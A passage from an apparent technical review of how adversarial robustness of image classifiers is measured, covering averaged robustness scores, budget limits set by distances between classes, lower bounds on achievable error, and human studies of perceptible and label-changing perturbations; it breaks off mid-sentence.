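Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, had to make exactly this choice. They proposed the average robust accuracy over all budgets from zero to a maximum, which is the area divided by its width, and used two maximums. They chose 16/255 because larger changes become visible, and 30/255 because beyond it people would no longer recognise the picture's class. They supported both limits with example pictures rather than a test with viewers. Several CIFAR-10 comparisons in their results have a different winner at each limit:

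| Comparison | Average up to 16/255 | Average up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own method with a smoothing setting of 10, against a setting of 1 | 44.69% against 44.26% | 28.09% against 29.69% |
| Training on clean and perturbed images, against perturbed images only | 52.22% against 52.05% | 34.89% against 36.07% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255, against 8/255 | 52.56% against 52.05% | 34.93% against 36.07% |

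In the last comparison, training at 8/255 gives a model the advantage only if the score covers large enough perturbations. However, the leads at 16/255 are all about half a point or less, and Bouniot and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. These reversals show that the score's upper limit can change which of two close models ranks higher, but they aren't evidence that it would reverse a large lead.

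The DOI stops only where the frontier reaches zero, which is still an upper limit. The most resistant image in the pool sets that limit, and it may lie well beyond the point where people can recognise the pictures. The frontier may also never reach zero. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 picture is right on about a tenth of them, and no perturbation can change its answer, so the index would be undefined if that classifier were in the pool. A maximum budget solves this, since the classifier would then score only 10%, but someone has to choose the maximum.

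### What an average rewards

An area score gives every budget the same weight. A point of accuracy at 28/255 counts as much as one at 2/255, and with a maximum of 30/255 almost half the range lies beyond the limit that Bouniot and colleagues set for visibility. A more general score would be

∫ w(ε) ρ(ε) dε

where the weight w(ε) reflects how much each budget matters. The usual test puts all the weight on a single budget, whereas the area spreads it evenly. Both are choices about which perturbations matter, and an even spread needs as much justification as a single point.

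Averages can also mislead people who design models. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied a metric closely related to the area score. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The more consistent the answers, the larger the distance within which the method can certify that the label won't change. Researchers commonly average this distance over a dataset, counting misclassified inputs as zero.

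This average rewards progress on easy inputs far more than on hard ones. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the share of an input's noisy copies that are classified correctly from 99% to 99.9% increases its certified distance from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the share from 0 to 76% on another input adds the same distance. Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high average if the tester uses enough noisy copies. They then changed the training procedure to discard hard images and concentrate on easy ones, and obtained the best average yet on CIFAR-10. Of ten earlier papers that tuned or designed their own models and claimed the best results, seven based that claim on this average alone.

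The formula for certified distance makes the bias unusually severe, so the figures don't apply directly to the DOI. But the DOI is also a mean distance, so a developer could raise it by making already robust images more robust while neglecting the rest. If it became the standard score, developers would probably fit their models to it, just as they may now fit them to 8/255.

Adding a model to the pool can change the other models' DOI scores but not their order, because all models share the same denominator. Suppose a third model joins A and B and achieves a distance of 30 on the second image, without beating the frontier on the others. The frontier's mean rises from 10.2 to 14.4, A's score falls from 75% to 53%, and B's from 69% to 49%, so A still leads. A DOI of 80% therefore can't be interpreted without a list of the other models, and it can't show that a model is robust enough for a given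 purpose. Scionis and colleagues have fixed and published their pool so that scores for new models remain comparable.

### When only part of the curve matters

Someone deploying a model often needs to know how robust it is over only one range of budgets. Bouniot and colleagues trained two versions of their defence on CIFAR-100 with different smoothing settings. At 2/255, the first version kept 42.46% accuracy and the second kept 47.09%. At 8/255, the first kept 28.77% and the second 24.02%. The curves cross at about 5/255. The first version has the higher average accuracy whether budgets are averaged up to 16/255 or 30/255, but the second would be the better choice for a system that meets only perturbations of 2/255.

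Scionis and colleagues accept this limitation. They advise practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters to them and to treat the area as a supplement to the curve. Dong and colleagues had already recommended reporting results mainly as curves in 2019.

The amount of computation required was once a reasonable objection to measuring the whole curve, and Risse and colleagues listed it among the limitations of their own method. It is a weaker objection now that minimum-norm attacks can trace the curve in one run. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, used such an attack to re-evaluate 12 robust models, although they first had to tune its settings for each model.

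With the curves available, a tester can mark the range of budgets that the system is likely to encounter and check whether the curves cross within it. If they don't, every budget in the range ranks the models in the same order. Scionis and colleagues show such a case with C9 and C6 under ℓ∞. After 4,000 passes per image, C9's curve was already entirely below C6's curve after 12,000. More passes could only lower C9's curve, so a tester could reject C9 after a third of the full number of passes. If the curves do cross within the range, the tester should report where they cross and choose the model that is more robust on the side where the expected disturbances fall.

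## How far apart are the classes, and what budget does that allow?

The dataset limits how large the perturbation budget can be, because pictures from different classes are only a certain distance apart. A budget equal to that distance lets an attacker turn one picture into the other. Even half that distance is too much, because an attacker can then turn both pictures into the same image, and no classifier can label that image correctly for both.

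### The half-distance limit

Let x and x′ be two inputs with different labels, a distance D apart. The ε-ball of an input is the set of points within ε of it, and a robust classifier must give the correct label throughout that ball.

- If ε ≥ D/2, the midpoint (x + x′)/2 lies in both balls. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it fails at x or at x′.
- If ε < D/2, the balls don't meet. Any z in both would give D ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ 2ε < D, which is impossible.

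The midpoint is always a legitimate picture, because each of its values lies between two legitimate values. (Image files store whole numbers, so the midpoint may need rounding, which can raise the limit by half of 1/255.)

Risse and colleagues call the distance from an input to the nearest input of another class the inter-class distance. They measured it on samples of 10,000 images from most of their datasets, with values from 0 to 1, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, had about 98,000. The table adds half of each smallest distance, which is the limit on the budget:

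| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112/255 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46/255 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34/255 | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.27 | 34/255 | 5.24 | 2.62 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 8.9/255 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

For traffic signs, the usual budget of 8/255 is just below the limit, which is half the smallest inter-class distance. The published value of that distance, 0.07, is rounded, so the limit could be anywhere from 8.3/255 to 9.6/255. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is impossible for traffic signs. Their largest inter-class distance is 0.62, so at 0.31 every sign's ball overlaps the ball of some sign from another class.

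The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in ℓ2 exceeds the traffic signs' limit of 0.45, even though both datasets consist of 32 by 32 colour images. A tester who used both CIFAR-10 budgets on traffic signs would exceed the ℓ2 limit, while staying just within the limit in the other norm.

MNIST allows much larger perturbations because, as Risse and colleagues point out, turning one digit into another almost always means flipping at least one pixel between near-black and near-white. A single such flip makes the ℓ∞ distance close to 1.

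Risse and colleagues use the full distance, at which a perturbation can turn one sample into another. They write that any classifier on CIFAR-10 must trade accuracy against robustness from about 0.25, but by the midpoint argument the trade-off starts at about 0.135. Anyone who takes budgets directly from their published distances will choose values up to twice as high as they should be, and would accept 16/255 on traffic signs.

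### Separation in the full training sets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the same distances on full training sets to find out whether robust models lose ordinary accuracy because the classes lie too close together. They call a dataset r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, so the definition already includes the factor of two. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes.

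| Dataset | Budget they took as typical | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half | Half divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

Test images were slightly further from training images of other classes, at 0.812, 0.220, 0.110 and 0.224. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual budgets are well below the separation. This holds for all four datasets, but the margin on SVHN is small, and the one on MNIST depends on their choice of 0.1 as the budget. At the larger MNIST budget of 0.3, the limit is only 1.2 times the budget.

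They also proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists for any r-separated data. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the input's own class stays the nearest. A classifier can therefore be correct on every input in the dataset when perturbations are smaller than half the smallest distance between classes, but no classifier can be if larger perturbations are allowed.

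Yang and colleagues argue from these results that current training methods cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, at least on such datasets. Earlier researchers had suggested that the trade-off might be inevitable.

### Outliers, duplicates and sample size

The minimum distance between classes depends on a single pair of images, and in a large dataset that pair often reflects an error in the data. Yang and colleagues had to leave out three of SVHN's 73,257 training images to get a minimum of 0.094. Two were copies of the same picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was a 5 labelled 1. With both copies included, the minimum is zero and the half-distance rule allows no perturbation. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates, each with one copy labelled cat and the other dog, and two very noisy images.

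Removing these images is reasonable but requires judgement. A mislabelled image is an error in the data, but a blurred traffic sign that resembles another sign is a legitimate part of the task. A tester should therefore inspect the closest pairs before reporting a minimum distance, and say which images they removed and why.

Adding images to the sample can also lower the minimum distance but never raise it, because the existing pairs remain. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 25 times as many pairs as a sample of 10,000, and their minimum distance is 0.212 instead of 0.27. This lowers the limit from 34/255 to 27/255. On MNIST, the minimum distance falls from 0.88 to 0.737. If the traffic signs' minimum distance fell by a similar proportion in a larger sample, their limit would drop from 8.9/255 to between 7/255 and 7.5/255, and a perturbation of 8/255 would exceed it.

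However, one conflicting pair in a set of 10,000 images forces only one error. A budget slightly above the limit therefore rules out a perfect score but could still allow 99.99% accuracy. To judge such a budget, a tester has to know how many errors it forces.

### The least error any classifier can have

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) showed how to count the forced errors for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Two images from different classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, and a classifier must fail on at least one of them. Counting the conflicts would overestimate the errors, because one image that the classifier fails on can conflict with many others.

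Suppose the data are three pictures of a 3 and three of a 7. The first 3 conflicts with all three 7s, and the second 3 conflicts with the last 7. There are four conflicts, but a classifier can get every picture right except the first two 3s. Any classifier must make at least two errors, because the first 3 conflicts with the first 7, the second 3 conflicts with the last 7, and these two pairs share no picture.

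The general method follows the same reasoning:

1. Compute the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
2. Mark the pairs that are at most 2ε apart.
3. Find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice. Standard matching algorithms do this quickly.
4. With M pairs in that set and k images per class, every classifier has an error of at least M/2k.

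In the example, M = 2 and k = 3, so the lowest possible error is 2/6, or 33%. The bound is exact for two classes because, by a classical theorem on matchings, there is always a set of M images whose removal eliminates every conflict. A classifier can therefore classify all the other images correctly and err only on those M.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. Under ℓ∞, the bound was almost always zero at budgets below 0.5, then jumped to 50% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. On CIFAR-10 it rose above zero only at budgets above 0.2 (51/255). This is nearly twice the limit of 27/255 set by the closest pair in the full training set, because a sample of two classes contains far fewer close pairs. At the time, defences had shown robustness on CIFAR-10 only up to 0.1.

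In the ℓ2 results, the bound is a poor predictor of what training can achieve. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet according to the bound, CIFAR-10 needed by far the largest budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

With more than two classes, conflicts can involve several images at once. Suppose three equally likely images come from three different classes. If the perturbation balls around all three share a point, an attacker can move every image there, and a classifier can be right about only one in three. If the balls meet only in pairs, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) included these larger conflicts and found they hardly matter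 at small budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, there were 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but none changed the bound. A tester can therefore usually consider only pairs.

Dai and colleagues then compared the bound on the full training sets with the best certified models:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Least possible error | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
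| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

The zeros are probably rounded, because the closest CIFAR-10 pair that Risse and colleagues found already conflicts at 1.81, and one forced error among 50,000 images is only 0.002%. Part of the gap comes from certification, which can understate a model's robustness.

These bounds are on how often a model gives a wrong answer. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends them to cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise in training. Cross-entropy also penalises low confidence in a correct answer. The extended bound also applies to every kind of model.

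### How far an existing error can spread

The matching bound describes the best possible classifier, which may make no errors on unperturbed data. Real models do make errors, and an attacker can exploit them by pushing other inputs into the region where the model is wrong. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much damage from such attacks is unavoidable in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*.

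Let E be the region where a model errs, and let E_ε be that region together with everything within ε of it. If μ(E) is the share of inputs that fall in E, the smallest possible damage for a model with an ordinary error of at least α is

h(α, ε) = min { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

In some high-dimensional mathematical distributions, this number is close to 1 even when α is 1% and ε is small, an effect called concentration of measure. Almost every input is then near any region of noticeable size, so no imperfect classifier can be robust.

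To test whether this holds for images, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for error regions that grow as little as possible. For ℓ∞, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then enlarged the region by ε and counted the test images inside it.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Test images in the error region | After enlarging it by the budget |
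|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

They also matched the ordinary error of the networks of Mądry and colleagues as closely as they could. On MNIST at 0.3, their region grew to 8.28%, compared with the real network's robust error of 10.70%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 29.21% and 52.96%. Concentration could therefore account for most of the MNIST network's robust error, but little more than half of the CIFAR-10 network's.

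These estimates are less certain than the matching bound. The search covers only regions of one shape, so a better region may exist and the true minimum may be lower than 29.21%. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate on a finite dataset like CIFAR-10. Finding a region also doesn't produce a classifier that errs only there.

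The search may also return an unrealistic region because it doesn't account for which images are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to regions where the labels are uncertain enough, which can raise the minimum but never lower it.

### Why a budget below the limit may still be too large

These methods can rule out a budget, but they don't show that a smaller one is sensible, partly because a robust classifier may exist that nobody can train. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on them at a budget of 0.031. Without the test images in training, their best network reached 52.3% under a ten-step PGD attack. A network can represent the robust solution, but current training methods don't produce it from the training images alone.

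For some artificial problems, no learning algorithm can reliably find a robust classifier, even though one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class problems in which one fragile input value always reveals the label, so a simple linear classifier is perfectly accurate. Each problem also has a perfectly robust classifier, which ignores that value and uses sturdier ones. But the rule linking the sturdier values to the label differs from problem to problem, and the training data don't contain enough information to learn it. Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, about the same as guessing. Natural images may be easier, but the theorem shows that separation between classes isn't enough to make a budget achievable.

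The other difficulty is that the space between samples is empty. Yang and colleagues' nearest-class classifier would label every picture within 26/255 of a CIFAR-10 cat as a cat, and the dataset has no pictures there to test whether this is correct. They acknowledge that their measurements cover only the samples, not the distribution they were drawn from.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, computed the least possible error for classifying cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. On the samples themselves, it stayed at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, though they warned that the bound for the true distribution might be higher. When they replaced each sample with a cloud of random variations around it, no classifier could have an error below 25% at a budget of 3 (presumably in ℓ2, since ℓ∞ distances can't exceed 1). The 25% figure depends on the shape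 they assumed for the clouds, just as the zero depends on assuming that nothing exists between the samples.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, account for inherently uncertain labels. They estimate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%, whereas the separation results would allow 100%. Researchers had reached 62.84% by 2023. The 67.49% limit may be too low, since the best model in the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues kept 67.9% accuracy under attack at 8/255, although attacks can overstate robustness.

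Some robustness is possible even when classes overlap. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for two classes, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies close to that of the best ordinary one. If ε is the perturbation budget, the gap is at most of order ε when the ordinary boundary is regular enough, and at most of order √ε otherwise. With the √ε bound, cutting the budget to a quarter only halves the guaranteed maximum gap.

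Pixel distance is also a weak measure of what separates the classes. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after assigning the labels at random. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. The smallest distance was 0.125 with random labels and 0.212 with the real ones, so the closest pairs in the dataset tend to share a class. For a typical photograph, though, the nearest picture of another class is about as far away as the nearest picture of any kind. That distance mostly reflects how much any two photographs differ, and is a poor indication of how large a change would alter what the picture shows.

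The MNIST budget of 0.3 is below the limit of 0.369, yet it lets an attacker add a faint grey stroke that closes the open side of a 3. We can't tell from the distances between digits in the dataset whether the result is still a 3, because that depends on how people read it.

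## What size of change do people notice, tolerate or misread?

Suppose an attacker gradually darkens a grey stroke across the open side of a handwritten 3. At some point people notice the stroke but still read the digit as a 3. As the stroke gets darker, they start to misread the digit, especially at a glance. Eventually the picture shows an 8, and 3 is no longer the correct label.

A robustness test can take its budget from any of three human limits:

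- The noticing limit is the size at which people can tell that a picture has changed. It matters when an attack has to get past someone who is watching.
- The tolerance limit is the size up to which people still answer correctly. It suits a system that takes over a job from people, such as spotting cars in bad weather.
- The label limit is the size at which the correct answer itself changes. It is a ceiling for any test that scores a model against the original labels, because above it the test can penalise correct answers.

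The tolerance limit and the label limit can differ greatly. For example, thick frost on a lens can hide a car from everyone, but the correct label is still "car" because there is one in the scene.

### How soon people notice a change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 pictures of birds, 224 pixels square. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of an 8/255 and a 1/255 attack, each next to an unaltered picture. They then almost always missed the smallest changes but flagged most pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

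These conditions favour detection. Participants knew what to look for, they could see five versions of the same photograph, and four out of five pictures contained an attack.

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, made the comparison easier still by showing the original picture on the left and the attacked version on the right. In their study, 36 people graded the differences in 31 such pairs as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2) or annoying (3). The researchers fitted a bell curve to the grades and estimated that a viewer would perceive the change 17% of the time at a perturbation size of 4/255, 48% at 8/255 and 78% at 16/255.

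The first of these estimates must be too low, and the second probably is too. They match the share of the fitted curve above grade 2, but a viewer who gives a grade of exactly 2 has also perceived the change. The average grade at 4/255 was 1.44, so between 22% and 44% of the grades must have been 2 or 3. At 8/255 the average was 1.96, so the share was between 48% and 96%.

Two later trials found much lower detection. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick the altered face out of three. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255, where chance is 33%. If people who couldn't see the change guessed at random, they saw it about 41% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which covers attacks on models that process both images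 and text, participants tried to tell 25 altered pictures from 25 clean ones.

| Viewers' task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge single bird pictures after seeing examples | most flagged | over 80% flagged | – |
| Grade the difference from the original, side by side | 22–44% perceived | 48–96% perceived | 77–100% perceived |
| Pick the altered face out of three | 35% correct | 61% correct | – |
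| Sort single pictures into altered and clean | – | 27% flagged | 42% flagged |

People flagged over 80% of attacked pictures in one trial and 27% in another at the same budget of 8/255. The pictures, instructions and attacks all differed, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* isolates the effect of the attack by comparing four attacks at 16/255. Ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and only about 30% from each of the two least visible ones. Because everyone had to choose half of the pictures, these figures don't measure how often people would notice each attack, but they do rank the attacks by visibility and show that ε alone is a poor guide to it.

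A threshold of 8/255 therefore can't be justified by claiming that nobody can see the change. Whether visibility matters depends on the attacker. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks on human viewers, attackers traditionally limit the norm of the change to avoid human detection. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too obvious to count as successful attacks, and that smaller ones are more dangerous because a human operator would miss them.

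That conclusion holds only if the system has a human operator. Many systems process pictures that nobody looks at, and some attackers, such as spammers, don't need to hide their changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, also point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example requires it to cause a mistake but not to be imperceptible. A tester should use the noticing limit only when someone will see the picture and would act on a suspicion.

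### When the correct answer changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used MNIST to investigate how often a permitted change, like the grey stroke on the 3, produces a different digit. They reversed the usual attack by searching for small changes that make people give a new label, then checked whether models gave the new label too.

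For each digit, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits to line them up with it, then used the closest match to guide the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the viewers gave the digit the same new label.

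| Change to the digit | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels on average when successful), by program | 55% |

The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore large enough to change the correct answer for at least a fifth of these digits. The true share could be higher, because the program missed many possible changes at a budget of 0.4, where a better search raised the share from 37% to 88%.

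A model that ignores changes that make people see a different digit gets credit for wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. Agreement fell to 12% on the images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people see another digit.

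Robust training made this problem worse. Among the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with them on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. The sample is small, but the pattern held across a series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people's new labels. Even networks trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

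Lowering the budget doesn't fully solve the problem. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the smallest change that gives it a different correct label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a different label }

A budget above ε*(x) requires the model to ignore a real change, while a smaller one leaves out larger changes that are harmless. In one ImageNet example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, although random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A model should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but an ℓ2 budget treats them alike. They also proved that constructing a distance measure without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task.

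### Invalid images in an ordinary test

Ordinary attacks, which are designed to fool a model, can accidentally change an image's correct label, producing an invalid adversarial image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted such images on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

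Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals. The team treated an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid and made up 28% of the network's failures and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, and many of these images clearly showed an object of another class. The others showed nothing recognisable.

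Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, or roughly 1,675 of them. The team assumed that people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, which gives (1,675 + 7,371)/10,000.

This figure is rough because only three people took part, all of them members of the team. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they misread more than a tenth of the originals too, and the attack explains only part of the missing 10%. The team's forecasts of how robust accuracy grows with computing power also level off near 90%, but three raters are too few to measure the human figure precisely enough to test that agreement.

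Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is one-sided, because the raters saw only the images the network got wrong. If the network kept the original label on an image that now shows something else, as the certified MNIST network did, the image stays in the test and counts as a success. A fair correction would also have people check a sample of the 7,371 successes.

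A few hundred invalid images hardly matter for weak models, but they make up more than a quarter of the failures for the best CIFAR-10 models. A model that scored well above 90% at 8/255 would probably be assigning the original labels to images they no longer fit.

### Attacks on robust models change more human answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed that the label limit depends on which model the attacker used. They altered ImageNet photographs of animals within an ℓ2 budget of 30, which is about 20/255 per colour value when spread evenly. People recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals.

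Random noise of that size didn't affect people's answers, and attacks on an ordinary network hardly did. When the attack targeted a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original animal. When a picture was optimised so that this network would classify it as a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

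A budget of 30 is ten times the customary ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, so this experiment doesn't show that the customary budget is too large. It does show that testers can't justify a budget just because people can read pictures with random noise of that size, since other pictures within the same distance may be unreadable. The experiment also suggests that the number of invalid images will grow as models become more robust, because attacks on robust models have to change features that people also use.

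There is some evidence of this at smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes two pictures attacked within 8/255. His model labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly agreed with it. Fort's evidence is weak because he chose the pictures and was defending his own method, "ensemble everything everywhere", against a published attack.

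### How much change people tolerate

Natural noise needs a different approach because nobody expects frost or blur to be invisible. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed that a vision system should cope with any change that doesn't affect human performance. They collected answers from about 2,000 people to find the range of such changes.

They first needed a common scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. Extra brightness makes a dark scene clearer and a bright one harder to read. Their measure, called visual change, uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a standard image-quality score that equals 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as quality gets worse:

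Δv = 1 − VIF

Δv is set to 0 if the change improves the picture (VIF above 1) or if people can't see it according to a second quality measure.

The experiment then worked as follows:

1. For each of eight transformations, the team made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, covering the full range of visual change.
2. Participants saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and said whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
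3. The team sorted the pairs into equal intervals of visual change and smoothed the results.
4. In each interval, a statistical test compared human performance with performance on unaltered pictures. The limit is the amount of visual change at which the drop becomes statistically significant.

They found two limits for each transformation. One marks where people's answers become less accurate, and the other marks where people stop giving the same answer they gave for the original, whether or not that answer was correct. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 for four of the transformations.

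| Transformation | ImageNet, correct answers | ImageNet, unchanged answers | CIFAR-10, correct answers | CIFAR-10, unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
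| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet, people recognised cars about as well as before until the fidelity score had fallen from 1 to 0.16. For contrast, their answers started to change at 0.28, but their accuracy held steady until 0.77. Accuracy can hold steady while answers change if new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancel out.

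In the standard ImageNet corruption benchmark, the severity levels that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose stay below the limit of what people tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but exceed it for brightness.

### What the 13 models failed

Hu and colleagues ran two tests on 13 image classifiers, using pictures altered within the human limits, and no model passed. The first test required a model to be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals, with 95% confidence. The second required it to give the same answers as it gave on the originals.

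The effect was small on ImageNet, where frost lowered a standard ResNet-50 network's score from 99.57% to 99.07% and the best model's from 99.74% to 99.54%. The drops on CIFAR-10 were larger, between 1.9 and 5.3 percentage points.

The comparison is also stricter for models than for people. A change counts as within the human range unless the data show that people got worse, but a model passes only if the data show that it did not. ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise had an estimated drop of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so the upper end of the confidence range was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.5 points. It failed because the upper end had to be zero or less. Even a model with exactly the same accuracy on both sets would fail this test.

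For the same reason, the human limits depend partly on the size of the study. With more participants, smaller drops in accuracy become significant, so the limits fall. Setting the limits where human accuracy drops by a fixed amount, such as two points, and allowing models the same drop would remove both problems.

The size of each model's drop in accuracy is still useful, for example to someone choosing a camera system. On CIFAR-10 with JPEG compression, one model ranked first of seven on the standard benchmark but fifth by its loss of accuracy within the human range.

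Human tolerance also gives a warning about budgets that are too generous. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, built CIFAR-10 images with large changes that leave a model's answer correct but make the picture hard for people to read. In a pilot with five participants, these were the results:

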